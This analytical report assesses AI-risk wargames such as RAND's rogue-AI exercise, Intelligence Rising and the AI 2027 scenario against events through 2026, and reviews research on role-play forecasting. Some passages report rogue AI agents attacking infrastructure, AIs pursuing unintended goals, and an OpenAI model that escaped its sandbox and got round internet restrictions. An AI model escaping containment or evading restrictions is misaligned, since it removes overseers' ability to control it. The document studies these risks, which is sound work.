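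Of the 50 places across RAND's four runs, 17 went to current or former officials, seven of them senior, and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials came from the defence, foreign affairs, finance and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. The mix ranged from one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, in the third run to 11 officials and no analysts in the fourth.

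RAND's observers sorted the discussions into seven issues players needed to settle, seven capabilities they wanted and five plans they wished already existed. The most important issue was who had carried out the attack. If it was China, players wanted a forceful response that would also stop Beijing from exploiting the chaos around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. A government cannot easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second.

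Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The capabilities on the list came from difficulties that players ran into during the game. All four groups wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but then realised that the government did not know which systems those were or how to reach the companies that ran them. Some of the manufacturers would be abroad. Players wanted a way to switch off selected machines, and some thought it would have to be physically built into them. They also wanted back-up systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, perhaps through a standing arrangement with AI companies,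 since most of the expertise is in the private sector. One group pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks that officials would use to co-ordinate the response.

In the two groups that discussed what to tell the public, some players wanted civilians to help, even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Both groups agreed that the government should have its messages ready, but neither could settle what it should ask people to do. That disagreement is probably more useful to an official than a recommendation to communicate well, because it identifies a decision that someone could make before a crisis.

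The players' emphasis on attribution is less surprising given that the designers withheld the attacker's identity and made responding to that uncertainty one of the decisions for turn one. Any group would have said that it needed to know who was responsible. The players themselves worked out that the best responses were incompatible, and that it would help to have a private channel to Beijing in place before the crisis. All four groups considered co-operation with China vital against a rogue AI. One group was made up entirely of officials and others mainly of analysts, so their agreement is mild evidence that the idea does not depend on who is playing. The evidence is only mild because each group worked from nearly the same script and discussed courses of action that RAND had written for them.

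RAND's note-takers recorded both what players asked for and what their discussion implied they would need, so the list of capabilities mixes requests with analysts' inferences. Smith and colleagues attach no costs to the seven capabilities, which makes it easier to want all of them. They present the list as a starting point, though, and have a sensible plan for testing it. In future runs, players may start with a tool for attributing the attack, and RAND can see whether they handle the crisis better with it. Capabilities that don't change players' decisions could then be removed from the list.

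### The exercise behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses its exercise in a third way, as input to a forecast. The exercise takes four hours with 8 to 14 players. The scenario begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any person can. China has stolen a copy, and both sides are using their AI to speed up their research. Players take the roles of governments, companies and others. In some versions one player represents the AIs, whose goals may differ from what their makers intended.

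By its own account, the group has run more than 30 of these exercises. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments sometimes realize what is happening too late, which leaves the leading company in charge. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

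The exercises fed into *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence that the group published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and three colleagues wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The group says that experience from more than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of people, informed the story, but it does not trace particular events to particular games. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given twist came from the players, from what the forecasters already expected, or from one of the hundreds of people who reviewed the drafts.

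The published story also influences the exercise, which now begins partway through it. The group chose to start in April 2027 because it regards that as the last moment in the story that comes close to "a robust prediction". After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme measures, and it uses players to explore what those might be. This is a reasonable way to divide the work between forecasters and players, but it means that new games cannot independently confirm the story. If 20 more groups start from the story's premise and arrive at something like one of its endings, they have mostly shown that the ending follows from the premise.

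The starting point also explains much of what players do. A four-hour game that opens with an AI already speeding up AI research is likely to reach superintelligence before it ends. China has already stolen the AI when the game begins, so players know from the start that security has failed. The group describes how often its endings occur with words such as "sometimes" and "in a few cases", much as the Intelligence Rising facilitators do. Even an exact count would not give the probability of a world war, because it would depend on the roles, the time limit and the facilitator's rulings.

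The agreement between Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise is only weak evidence that either is accurate. Cyberattacks occur in every AI Futures game, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising. Both also feature a race between the United States and China, a crisis over Taiwan and governments that act late. But the two groups draw on overlapping circles of people who worry about AI risk, and both build the race and the hacking into their designs. Agreement would count for more if it came from a game whose designers expected something else, such as a slow spread of AI through the economy, but whose players still stole one another's models.

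### The companies' own exercises

AI companies now run exercises of their own. On 9 October, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They expect it to be a large cyberattack that cuts people off from banks, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, and said the company does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

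The premise is close to RAND's, but RAND's players wanted to know how to stop the attack, while the company planners, according to Curi, are mainly preparing for the public and political revolt that would follow. Their main response is to educate members of Congress as fast as they can. They do not think that regulation can pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. This may be useful to the companies, but it would do little for a hospital that had lost its power. OpenAI's exercises may, however, cover far more than the political consequences.

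It is also unclear how much of this planning is a foresight game. Curi does not say whether anyone takes on a role or faces new information partway through, so the executives may be holding an ordinary planning meeting about what could go wrong. Much of what she reports sounds like assumptions the planners started with. They assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down but would struggle because Congress understands the technology poorly, the economy depends on AI investment, and people have already downloaded many powerful models. These assumptions are reasonable, but Curi does not report that any of them came out of an exercise.

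Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, which means between April and October 2027. This forecast can be checked because it has a date, unlike the warning in Event 201's name. But it is insiders' opinion, not the result of a game, and people who already expect a disaster within a year are likely to write scenarios that contain one.

Curi reports no findings from the sessions. If OpenAI's teams learned, for example, that they could not quickly tell a bank whether one of their models was attacking it, the bank and the officials in RAND's imaginary meeting would need to know that before the attack.

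## How do the AI wargames compare with events since?

Some of the AI wargames are now old enough to compare with events. Avin's group wrote the rules of Intelligence Rising in 2019 and 2020. The AI Futures Project published its scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025, and RAND began its Robot Insurgency exercises that spring. The table covers events up to early December 2026 and shows where each claim came from.

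| Game | Claim | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | AI advances faster than the designers expect (premise) | By 2024 the designers think the game's pace was closer than their own estimates | Matched |
| Intelligence Rising | Technology giants build the leading AI (premise) | Start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders | Missed |
| Intelligence Rising | Rivals steal AI models or research secrets (players) | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models' answers | Matched in part: copying, not theft of the models |
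| Intelligence Rising | Governments react slowly (rules and players) | Washington makes Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 | Matched on reacting, missed on speed |
| Intelligence Rising | No team delays deploying the final-stage AI (players) | OpenAI pauses training in September 2026, and Anthropic announces a delay in November | Too early |
| Intelligence Rising | China seizes Taiwan's main chip maker, in about a third of recent games (players) | No invasion | Too early |
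| AI Futures exercise | No major government intervention before AI can do a research engineer's job (premise) | The same June order | Missed, if the order counts as major |
| AI Futures exercise | China has stolen a leading model by April 2027 (premise) | Not yet due | Too early |
| AI 2027 | The best AI scores 85 per cent on a coding test by mid-2025 (authors) | 74.5 per cent | Missed |
| AI 2027 | The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 (authors) | About $20 billion | Matched |
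| Robot Insurgency | AI agents attack Los Angeles 12 to 18 months after play (premise) | No such attack | Missed, but RAND never forecast it |

Adding up the matches would be a mistake, because some of these claims could easily have failed and others could hardly fail at all.

### The technology tree

Intelligence Rising was most accurate about the speed of AI progress, which its designers fixed before anyone played. They set it faster than their median estimate, partly to shake players' expectations and partly so that the game would end while world politics still looked familiar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they never meant to persuade players that this pace was accurate. To their chagrin, it turned out to be more accurate than their own estimates.

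So the designers' real forecast was too slow, and the faster pace they had chosen partly for teaching was closer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which experts and professional forecasters also underestimated AI's results, on every benchmark whose forecast date has since passed. Anyone who had assumed faster progress, for any reason, would have done better than them.

The shape of the tree has held up too, since developers now combine its two branches, language and learning by trial and error, in their leading models. The designers also expected a burst of popular AI products, but they did not foresee ChatGPT and admit that its arrival caught them unprepared. They judge the tree a "surprisingly reasonable" model of progress up to 2024, but nobody else can check this level by level because they published no list of the tree's levels with expected years.

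The wargames were less accurate about who would build the technology. The designers sensibly left out teams without advanced research, but this relied on knowing who would have that research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small start-ups went on to produce the best-performing products, while in the game a start-up could appear only as a shock that the facilitator announced. Microsoft was partly a stand-in for OpenAI. The designers chose it mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last.

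OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies that had to decide in 2026 whether to stop training, and neither had a team in the game. This could have affected the results, because a start-up whose whole business is AI has more to lose by waiting than Microsoft, which sells other things.

### Stolen models

Theft of either research secrets or a model's weights came up in every game, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

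The nearest real event so far is a different kind of copying. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A company distils a model by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers, which produces an imitation without obtaining the weights. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

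The players were right that companies that are behind will try to catch up by copying the leader, but they were less useful on the method. An official who had learned about the problem only from Intelligence Rising would have prepared for a break-in. Guarding a data centre against hackers doesn't stop distillation, because the copier can be a paying customer, so the leading company has to notice suspicious patterns of use.

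Theft of model weights could still happen. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project was still warning that China could probably steal the recipe for a much more capable AI, and perhaps the weights too.

### A fast government

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. It reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

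The facilitators never specified how late a government must be to count as slow, so these events can fairly be read as supporting or contradicting the game's storyline of late, reactive government. The department acted on models already in use and reversed itself in under three weeks, which fits the storyline. But officials also overruled a leading AI company without waiting for a disaster, which counts against it.

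The June events count more strongly against the game's rules. A government team in Intelligence Rising can take two policy actions every two years, but the real administration took two in a month. If designers doubled or tripled the allowance, government teams might well keep up better.

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, play starts in April 2027. The project's *About Us* page justifies that date partly by arguing that major government intervention was unlikely before a company had built an automated research engineer. Washington's June order came before any company had announced one. A 19-day withdrawal may not count as "major", but the assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025.

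### Would a real company wait?

In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying a final-stage system because of imminent safety concerns, even when the facilitator offered the choice. In 2026, two real companies did stop some of their work.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computer system in which the company tests models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The new precautions were not enough, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). In September, an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached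 a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company will put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its makers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

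These pauses differ from the choice in the game, so they don't show that the players were too cynical. Most are pauses in training, during which a company can keep selling its existing products, while a team in the final turn holds a finished system that rivals may be about to match. The models involved are also far less advanced than the game's final-stage systems. A company with a system that advanced might be more careful, or might feel that it had to beat its rivals, and we can't tell which from a pause in 2026.

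The time scales also differ greatly. A turn in Intelligence Rising lasts two years. OpenAI's September pause took up 1.5 per cent of that and Anthropic's planned delay about 6 per cent. Teams could not record pauses that short, so "no team delayed" means only that no team gave up a whole turn. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

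The real pauses look more like the games in which some players stopped development before anyone had reached the final stage, which often led to a better ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called such caution "perhaps less realistic". It seems a little more realistic now, although the players in those games were buying time to verify that AI was safe, which would surely take longer than 11 days.

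On deployment, Anthropic announced that it has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. If its competitors keep releasing theirs and Anthropic still holds back for many months, that will be real evidence that a company can delay a release with rivals close behind. But the evidence will only be about today's models, which Anthropic can keep using internally.

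Agreement between companies has been harder to reach. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that getting competitors to agree might be difficult. Companies have since paused separately. This fits the game's storyline that co-operation is hard, though most people would have predicted that without playing.

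### AI 2027's report card

The AI 2027 scenario contains numbers and dates, so its record is much easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They worked out how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75 per cent.

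One clear miss was the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software faults. The best score was 72 per cent when the scenario was written, and the scenario predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5 per cent, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion by October 2025, rather than in June as predicted.

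The authors also graded the story's qualitative predictions and found most of them on track. They expected AI "personal assistants" to struggle to attract users while coding agents began to change programmers' work, and both happened. In the story, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead at no more than two months. The authors admitted that some of their correct statements were already true when they wrote them.

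The authors were fair-minded in marking their own work. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions would have given a more flattering 75 per cent, but seven of them concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. Their treatment of the graph showing how long a task AI could complete is more debatable, because the published version contained an error. Progress has run at 66 per cent of the pace on the published line and 104 per cent of the pace on a corrected one. The forecast should be judged against the published line, since that is what readers saw.

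The other choice concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. That measure scored very low, mostly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. One of them defended this in an exchange with a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, saying they had changed their minds more about the starting level than about the rate of progress.

A scenario graded by pace is also hard to refute. When events moved at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the authors concluded that events were following the scenario more slowly, and they moved its dates back. They had not said beforehand how slow events would have to be for them to abandon the scenario itself.

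### Away from 2027 and back

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) have moved a good deal. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by his co-author Scott Alexander. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly four times in five.

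By February 2026 Kokotajlo expected AI to take over coding completely in 2029, and Lifland expected this in the early 2030s. In April Kokotajlo brought his median forecast forward to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

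Their main evidence was a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Put together, these give the speed-up due to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The authors estimate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Under their own model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

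The 1.7 speed-up depends on uncertain estimates. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.08. METR called the 80 per cent figure a guess, and it removed some of the evidence behind its explanation from the public version. It is therefore too early to say whether the scenario, which looked too fast in February, will prove too slow.

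### How much credit the exercises deserve

Kokotajlo and colleagues list wargames as one of five sources for AI 2027, alongside trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. The predictions they have graded so far almost certainly owe little to the wargames. Those predictions include coding scores and revenue, which players do not generate by acting as presidents and company bosses for four hours. The team extrapolated trends, and a forecasting company, FutureSearch, supplied independent revenue forecasts. The published version of the exercise also begins in April 2027, well after the period the team has graded.

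Forecasters who used no game have done about as well. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey whose respondents predicted a coding score of 88 per cent for the end of 2025, against an actual 81. They also underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half. AI 2027 did better on revenue but also overestimated coding performance.

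Anything the exercises added would be in the later part of the scenario, where governments consider extreme measures and have to guess what their rivals will do. None of the events in that part are due yet. The authors wrote the scenario in stages, then scrapped it and started again. If they had published the drafts from before and after each exercise, readers could have seen what the players changed.

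### What a checkable output needs

Vague storylines are easy to match because something that fits them nearly always happens. Suppose that, over two years, an event resembling "governments react late" has a 95 per cent chance of occurring if the game's designers understand politics well, and a 90 per cent chance if they don't. A reader who starts out undecided about the designers and then sees such an event should raise the chance that they understand politics from 50 per cent to only

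0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent

A storyline that fits almost any future tells the reader almost nothing, however often it comes true.

A checkable output needs a date, a threshold and a probability. "Rivals steal models" could become "There is a 30 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, the US government will have publicly confirmed that a foreign state copied the weights of a leading American model." The distillation advisory would clearly not count. Outsiders must also be able to observe whether the threshold has been met. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher is weak on this point, because a company is unlikely to announce that it would rather lose its staff than its AI.

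Because the forecast gives a probability, it can be scored. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the theft occurs, the 30 per cent forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and if it does not, it scores 0.09. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. One score means little, since events with a 30 per cent chance sometimes happen, but an average over a hundred forecasts would show whether a group had any forecasting skill. Lifland and colleagues learned in November from a stated probability, the 4 per cent, how badly their model might be wrong.

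Collecting such forecasts would add a few minutes to a debrief. If ten players in each of the 43 reviewed games of Intelligence Rising had each written down five forecasts with probabilities, there would now be more than 2,000, and many could already be checked.

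## Can role-play predict what people will decide?

An organiser can get a forecast from a role-play by running the same short game many times with different people and counting the endings, without asking any player for a probability. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) gives the example of a pay dispute in which management's offer leads to a strike in four sessions out of five, so the forecast is an 80 per cent chance of a strike. J. Scott Armstrong, of the Wharton School, and Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington, tested the method on real disputes. Their experiments test only one of the four kinds of accuracy, whether players make the decisions that real people would.

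### Eight disguised conflicts

For each dispute, the researchers wrote a short description, usually with the names changed, and a list of possible decisions. Some people, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Others, also mostly students, each took a role and negotiated with the other side until they agreed or ran out of time, then marked the result on the same list. Green also emailed the material to game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and asked for their predictions.

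*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives the percentage of correct answers for eight disputes. The chance column shows the expected score from picking from the list at random.

| Dispute | Chance | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
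| American football players demand 55 per cent of clubs' revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker offers to sell through a supermarket chain | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers at a steel company argue over buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
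| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did no better than the students, and neither group did much better than chance. Role-players were right twice as often. Most people would not have expected this. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess the results, their median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be only

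0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004

The gap widens if a forecaster takes the most common answer for each dispute. The most common role-play answer was right in seven of the eight disputes, and the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. This is a good reason to run many sessions. Armstrong recommends about ten, half of them using a differently worded description. He found little evidence that elaborate staging improves accuracy and would spend the money on more sessions.

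Most of the benefit seems to come from the two sides interacting. Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the disputes and asked them to think about the situation from the parties' point of view, without acting it out. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles. In *Role Thinking*, a later experiment on nine conflicts, students who only thought about the roles were right 33 per cent of the time and naval postgraduates who did the same were right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for chance and 60 per cent for role-players. Armstrong thinks this is because a negotiation is a series of moves and replies, which is very hard to work through alone.

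### The football strike

Early in 1982 the union for players in America's National Football League said it would demand 55 per cent of the clubs' gross revenue. The players' contract ran until July. Armstrong wrote a description of the dispute from press reports before negotiations began. In a typical session, two people prepared for 20 minutes as the owners and two as the players, and then the pairs met across a conference table. Six of the ten role-play predictions were for a strike, compared with four of the 15 from people who had only read the description. An insurance company was selling strike cover on the assumption that a strike was much less likely. Armstrong's forecast of a strike appeared in the Philadelphia Inquirer on 8 July, and the players walked out that autumn.

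This is the most convincing of the eight cases, because nobody knew the outcome when Armstrong wrote the description. But the result depends heavily on the list of possible decisions. Green lists four: no strike, a short strike, a medium one and a long one. He counts only a long strike as correct, which makes 29 per cent of the game theorists right, although 88 per cent predicted a strike of some length. Armstrong describes his 60 per cent as the share of role-plays that led to a strike, and the two researchers' accounts disagree on whether that means any strike or a long one. If it means any strike, the game theorists did better than the role-players. If it means a long strike, the role-players were right about twice as often.

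### How far to trust the 62 per cent

Eight disputes is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, but how the researchers chose them matters more. People tend to write up disputes that ended surprisingly, and readers of the descriptions will get those endings wrong. In the first three rows of the table, all from Armstrong's earlier work, students did worse than random guessing, which suggests that these endings were surprising. In the five disputes that Green added, students averaged 43 per cent and role-players 66, against a chance score of 30. Role-play's lead over the students' own judgement therefore falls from 44 percentage points in Armstrong's cases to 23 in Green's. The smaller figure is still a large advantage, and it is probably the fairer estimate.

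Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, tested whether role-play only does better when a dispute ends unexpectedly. He split an earlier set of six cases into easy and hard ones, and role-play cut the error by about half in both. This is reasonable evidence against that bias. But the disputes were not a random sample, so 62 per cent is not the chance that a role-play will correctly predict the next one.

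The fixed lists also made the task easier than real forecasting. In six of the eight disputes, the researchers wrote the list after the dispute was over, so they could include the real decision. A forecaster in the middle of a crisis has to think of that decision first. Even so, when Green asked five people to compare the lists with what had happened, in three disputes most of the five thought no option matched completely. A free-form wargame has no list, so its players could come up with thousands of endings.

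The game theorists may have had a poor chance to show what they could do. For the first study, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), Green wrote to 558 of them and received predictions from 21, who were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. There is no sign that they built formal models. Some commentators suggested that game theory might work better for other kinds of conflict. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002) that role-play was still the better choice. He then tested three new disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for role-players.

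Green's second study is a useful replication, but he ran it himself, and Armstrong was closely involved. Armstrong supplied several of the disputes and, with the editor's permission, told Green that the journal would accept the first paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. Armstrong disclosed this and urged people who believe in game theory to repeat the work. A replication by one of them would add much more than another by Green or Armstrong.

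The number of parties also limits how well role-play predicts decisions, which matters for foresight games. Students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia have staged mock party conventions since 1908 to predict presidential nominees. They were right 13 times out of 18 up to 1984. But for the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times, so a large role-play had no advantage over a survey. Role-play has predicted best when two sides meet at a table. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a game with as many parties as Crimson Contagion would predict decisions well.

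### When a role changes the player

Armstrong left one case out of the later totals because the players met no opponent. In 83 groups across 12 countries, people played directors of a drug company after medical scientists had unanimously advised taking one of its drugs, Panalba, off the market. No group withdrew the drug, and 76 per cent decided to keep selling it and fight the ban, as the real company had done. The game theorists also had their best result on this case, at 84 per cent, so leaving it out makes role-play look better against them. Including it barely changes the overall conclusion, because role-play still leads by 64 per cent to 37.

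When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do in the Panalba case as themselves, only 2 per cent chose to keep selling the drug and fight. The role made people behave much worse than they said they would, and more like the real directors. This suggests that even if the players who refused to delay deployment in Intelligence Rising were more reckless than they would be in their own lives, the result could still be realistic. But Panalba is a single case, and Armstrong made up some details to make it obvious how extreme it was.

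He also admits that nobody knows whether it is better to ask players what they would do in the job or what they think the real person would do. He advises running some sessions each way and trusting the forecast less if the results differ.

### Changing one thing at a time

Green and Armstrong could compare their players' decisions with historical ones, but researchers who study new weapons often can't, because few or no leaders have faced the decision being studied. Some of these researchers instead run what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game.

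Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran such a game for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with 580 players in 115 teams at places including the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose neighbour seizes a border region and, in a second scenario, invades. The researchers randomly assigned teams to have a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear missiles, to learn that the neighbour had the same weapon against them, both, or neither. There was no opposing team and no adjudication, so every team faced the same events.

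The game's results went against many scholars' expectation that a country afraid of losing control of its missiles would be tempted to fire first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams with only the cyber weapon used them, as did 11 per cent of those with both the cyber weapon and the vulnerability. No other teams did. Players who knew about their own vulnerability often said that it had made them more cautious.

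These percentages represent only a few teams. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, there were about 28 in each condition, so roughly six teams and three teams used nuclear weapons. If the cyber weapon had no effect, the chance that all nine would be among the teams that held it is about

0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002

So the weapon almost certainly made a difference in the game, but the gap between six teams and three could easily be luck.

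A less expected result was that many vulnerable teams wrote plans to protect themselves from the cyber weapon by letting junior commanders launch or by automating the launch decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked the command system. The researchers had listed delegation and automation among the dangers to look for, but did not tell the players to choose them.

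*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used the same approach with 28 people with military experience, in seven teams. In the scenario, a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, and three that its crew of four had died. All three teams told of the deaths recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did.

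Only the three teams that had lost a crew called for strikes. Although there were only seven teams, this result would be unlikely by chance. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so if the deaths made no difference, the chance of this exact match would be 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg reports that a survey experiment with military officers also supported the result. His explanation fits the games less neatly. He expected teams that lost a drone to worry less about looking weak, but the worry came up in both sets of games.

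Real events had already shown a similar pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Lin-Greenberg opens his article with these two cases, so the games did not predict them. The games allow a cleaner comparison, since the two real incidents differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew.

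Such experiments can also find no effect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games the center held in 2023 with players who had at least ten years' national security experience. The organisers varied how far a rival power had built AI into its national security system, but this had no observable effect on strategy.

None of these games can show how often real leaders would act as the players did. Suppose that leaders would order strikes 60 per cent of the time after losing a crew and 20 per cent after losing a drone, and that players, who have nothing at stake, are 20 percentage points more willing to order strikes in either case. Players would then order strikes 80 per cent and 40 per cent of the time. Both figures would be too high, but the 40-point difference between them would be correct.

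This works only if the players' error is the same in both conditions, which is far from certain. People probably feel less anger over four fictional deaths than a president would over four real ones, so the drone game probably understates the difference. The cyber game may overstate it, because players who find a special weapon in their briefing may feel they are supposed to use it. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made their cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Their game is good evidence that such a weapon can make leaders overconfident, but the 21 per cent figure is almost no help in estimating the risk of nuclear war.

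### Students and senior officials

Students are cheaper than ministers and have more free time, but Lin-Greenberg cites research both for and against the idea that they behave the same way. Armstrong mentions a 1977 review of political role-playing that found similar results with experts and novices, and concludes that who plays the roles matters less than people think.

In Green's role-play of a nurses' dispute, two of the 22 groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. The other groups typically finished within an hour, but these two were still negotiating after an hour and a half, when Green stopped them. When he asked how they thought the talks would have ended, both chose the real settlement, as did 16 of the other 20 groups. Two groups are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that students may be a better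 guide to how a dispute will end than to how long it will take. That would matter in a pandemic exercise, where a decision that comes a week late may be useless.

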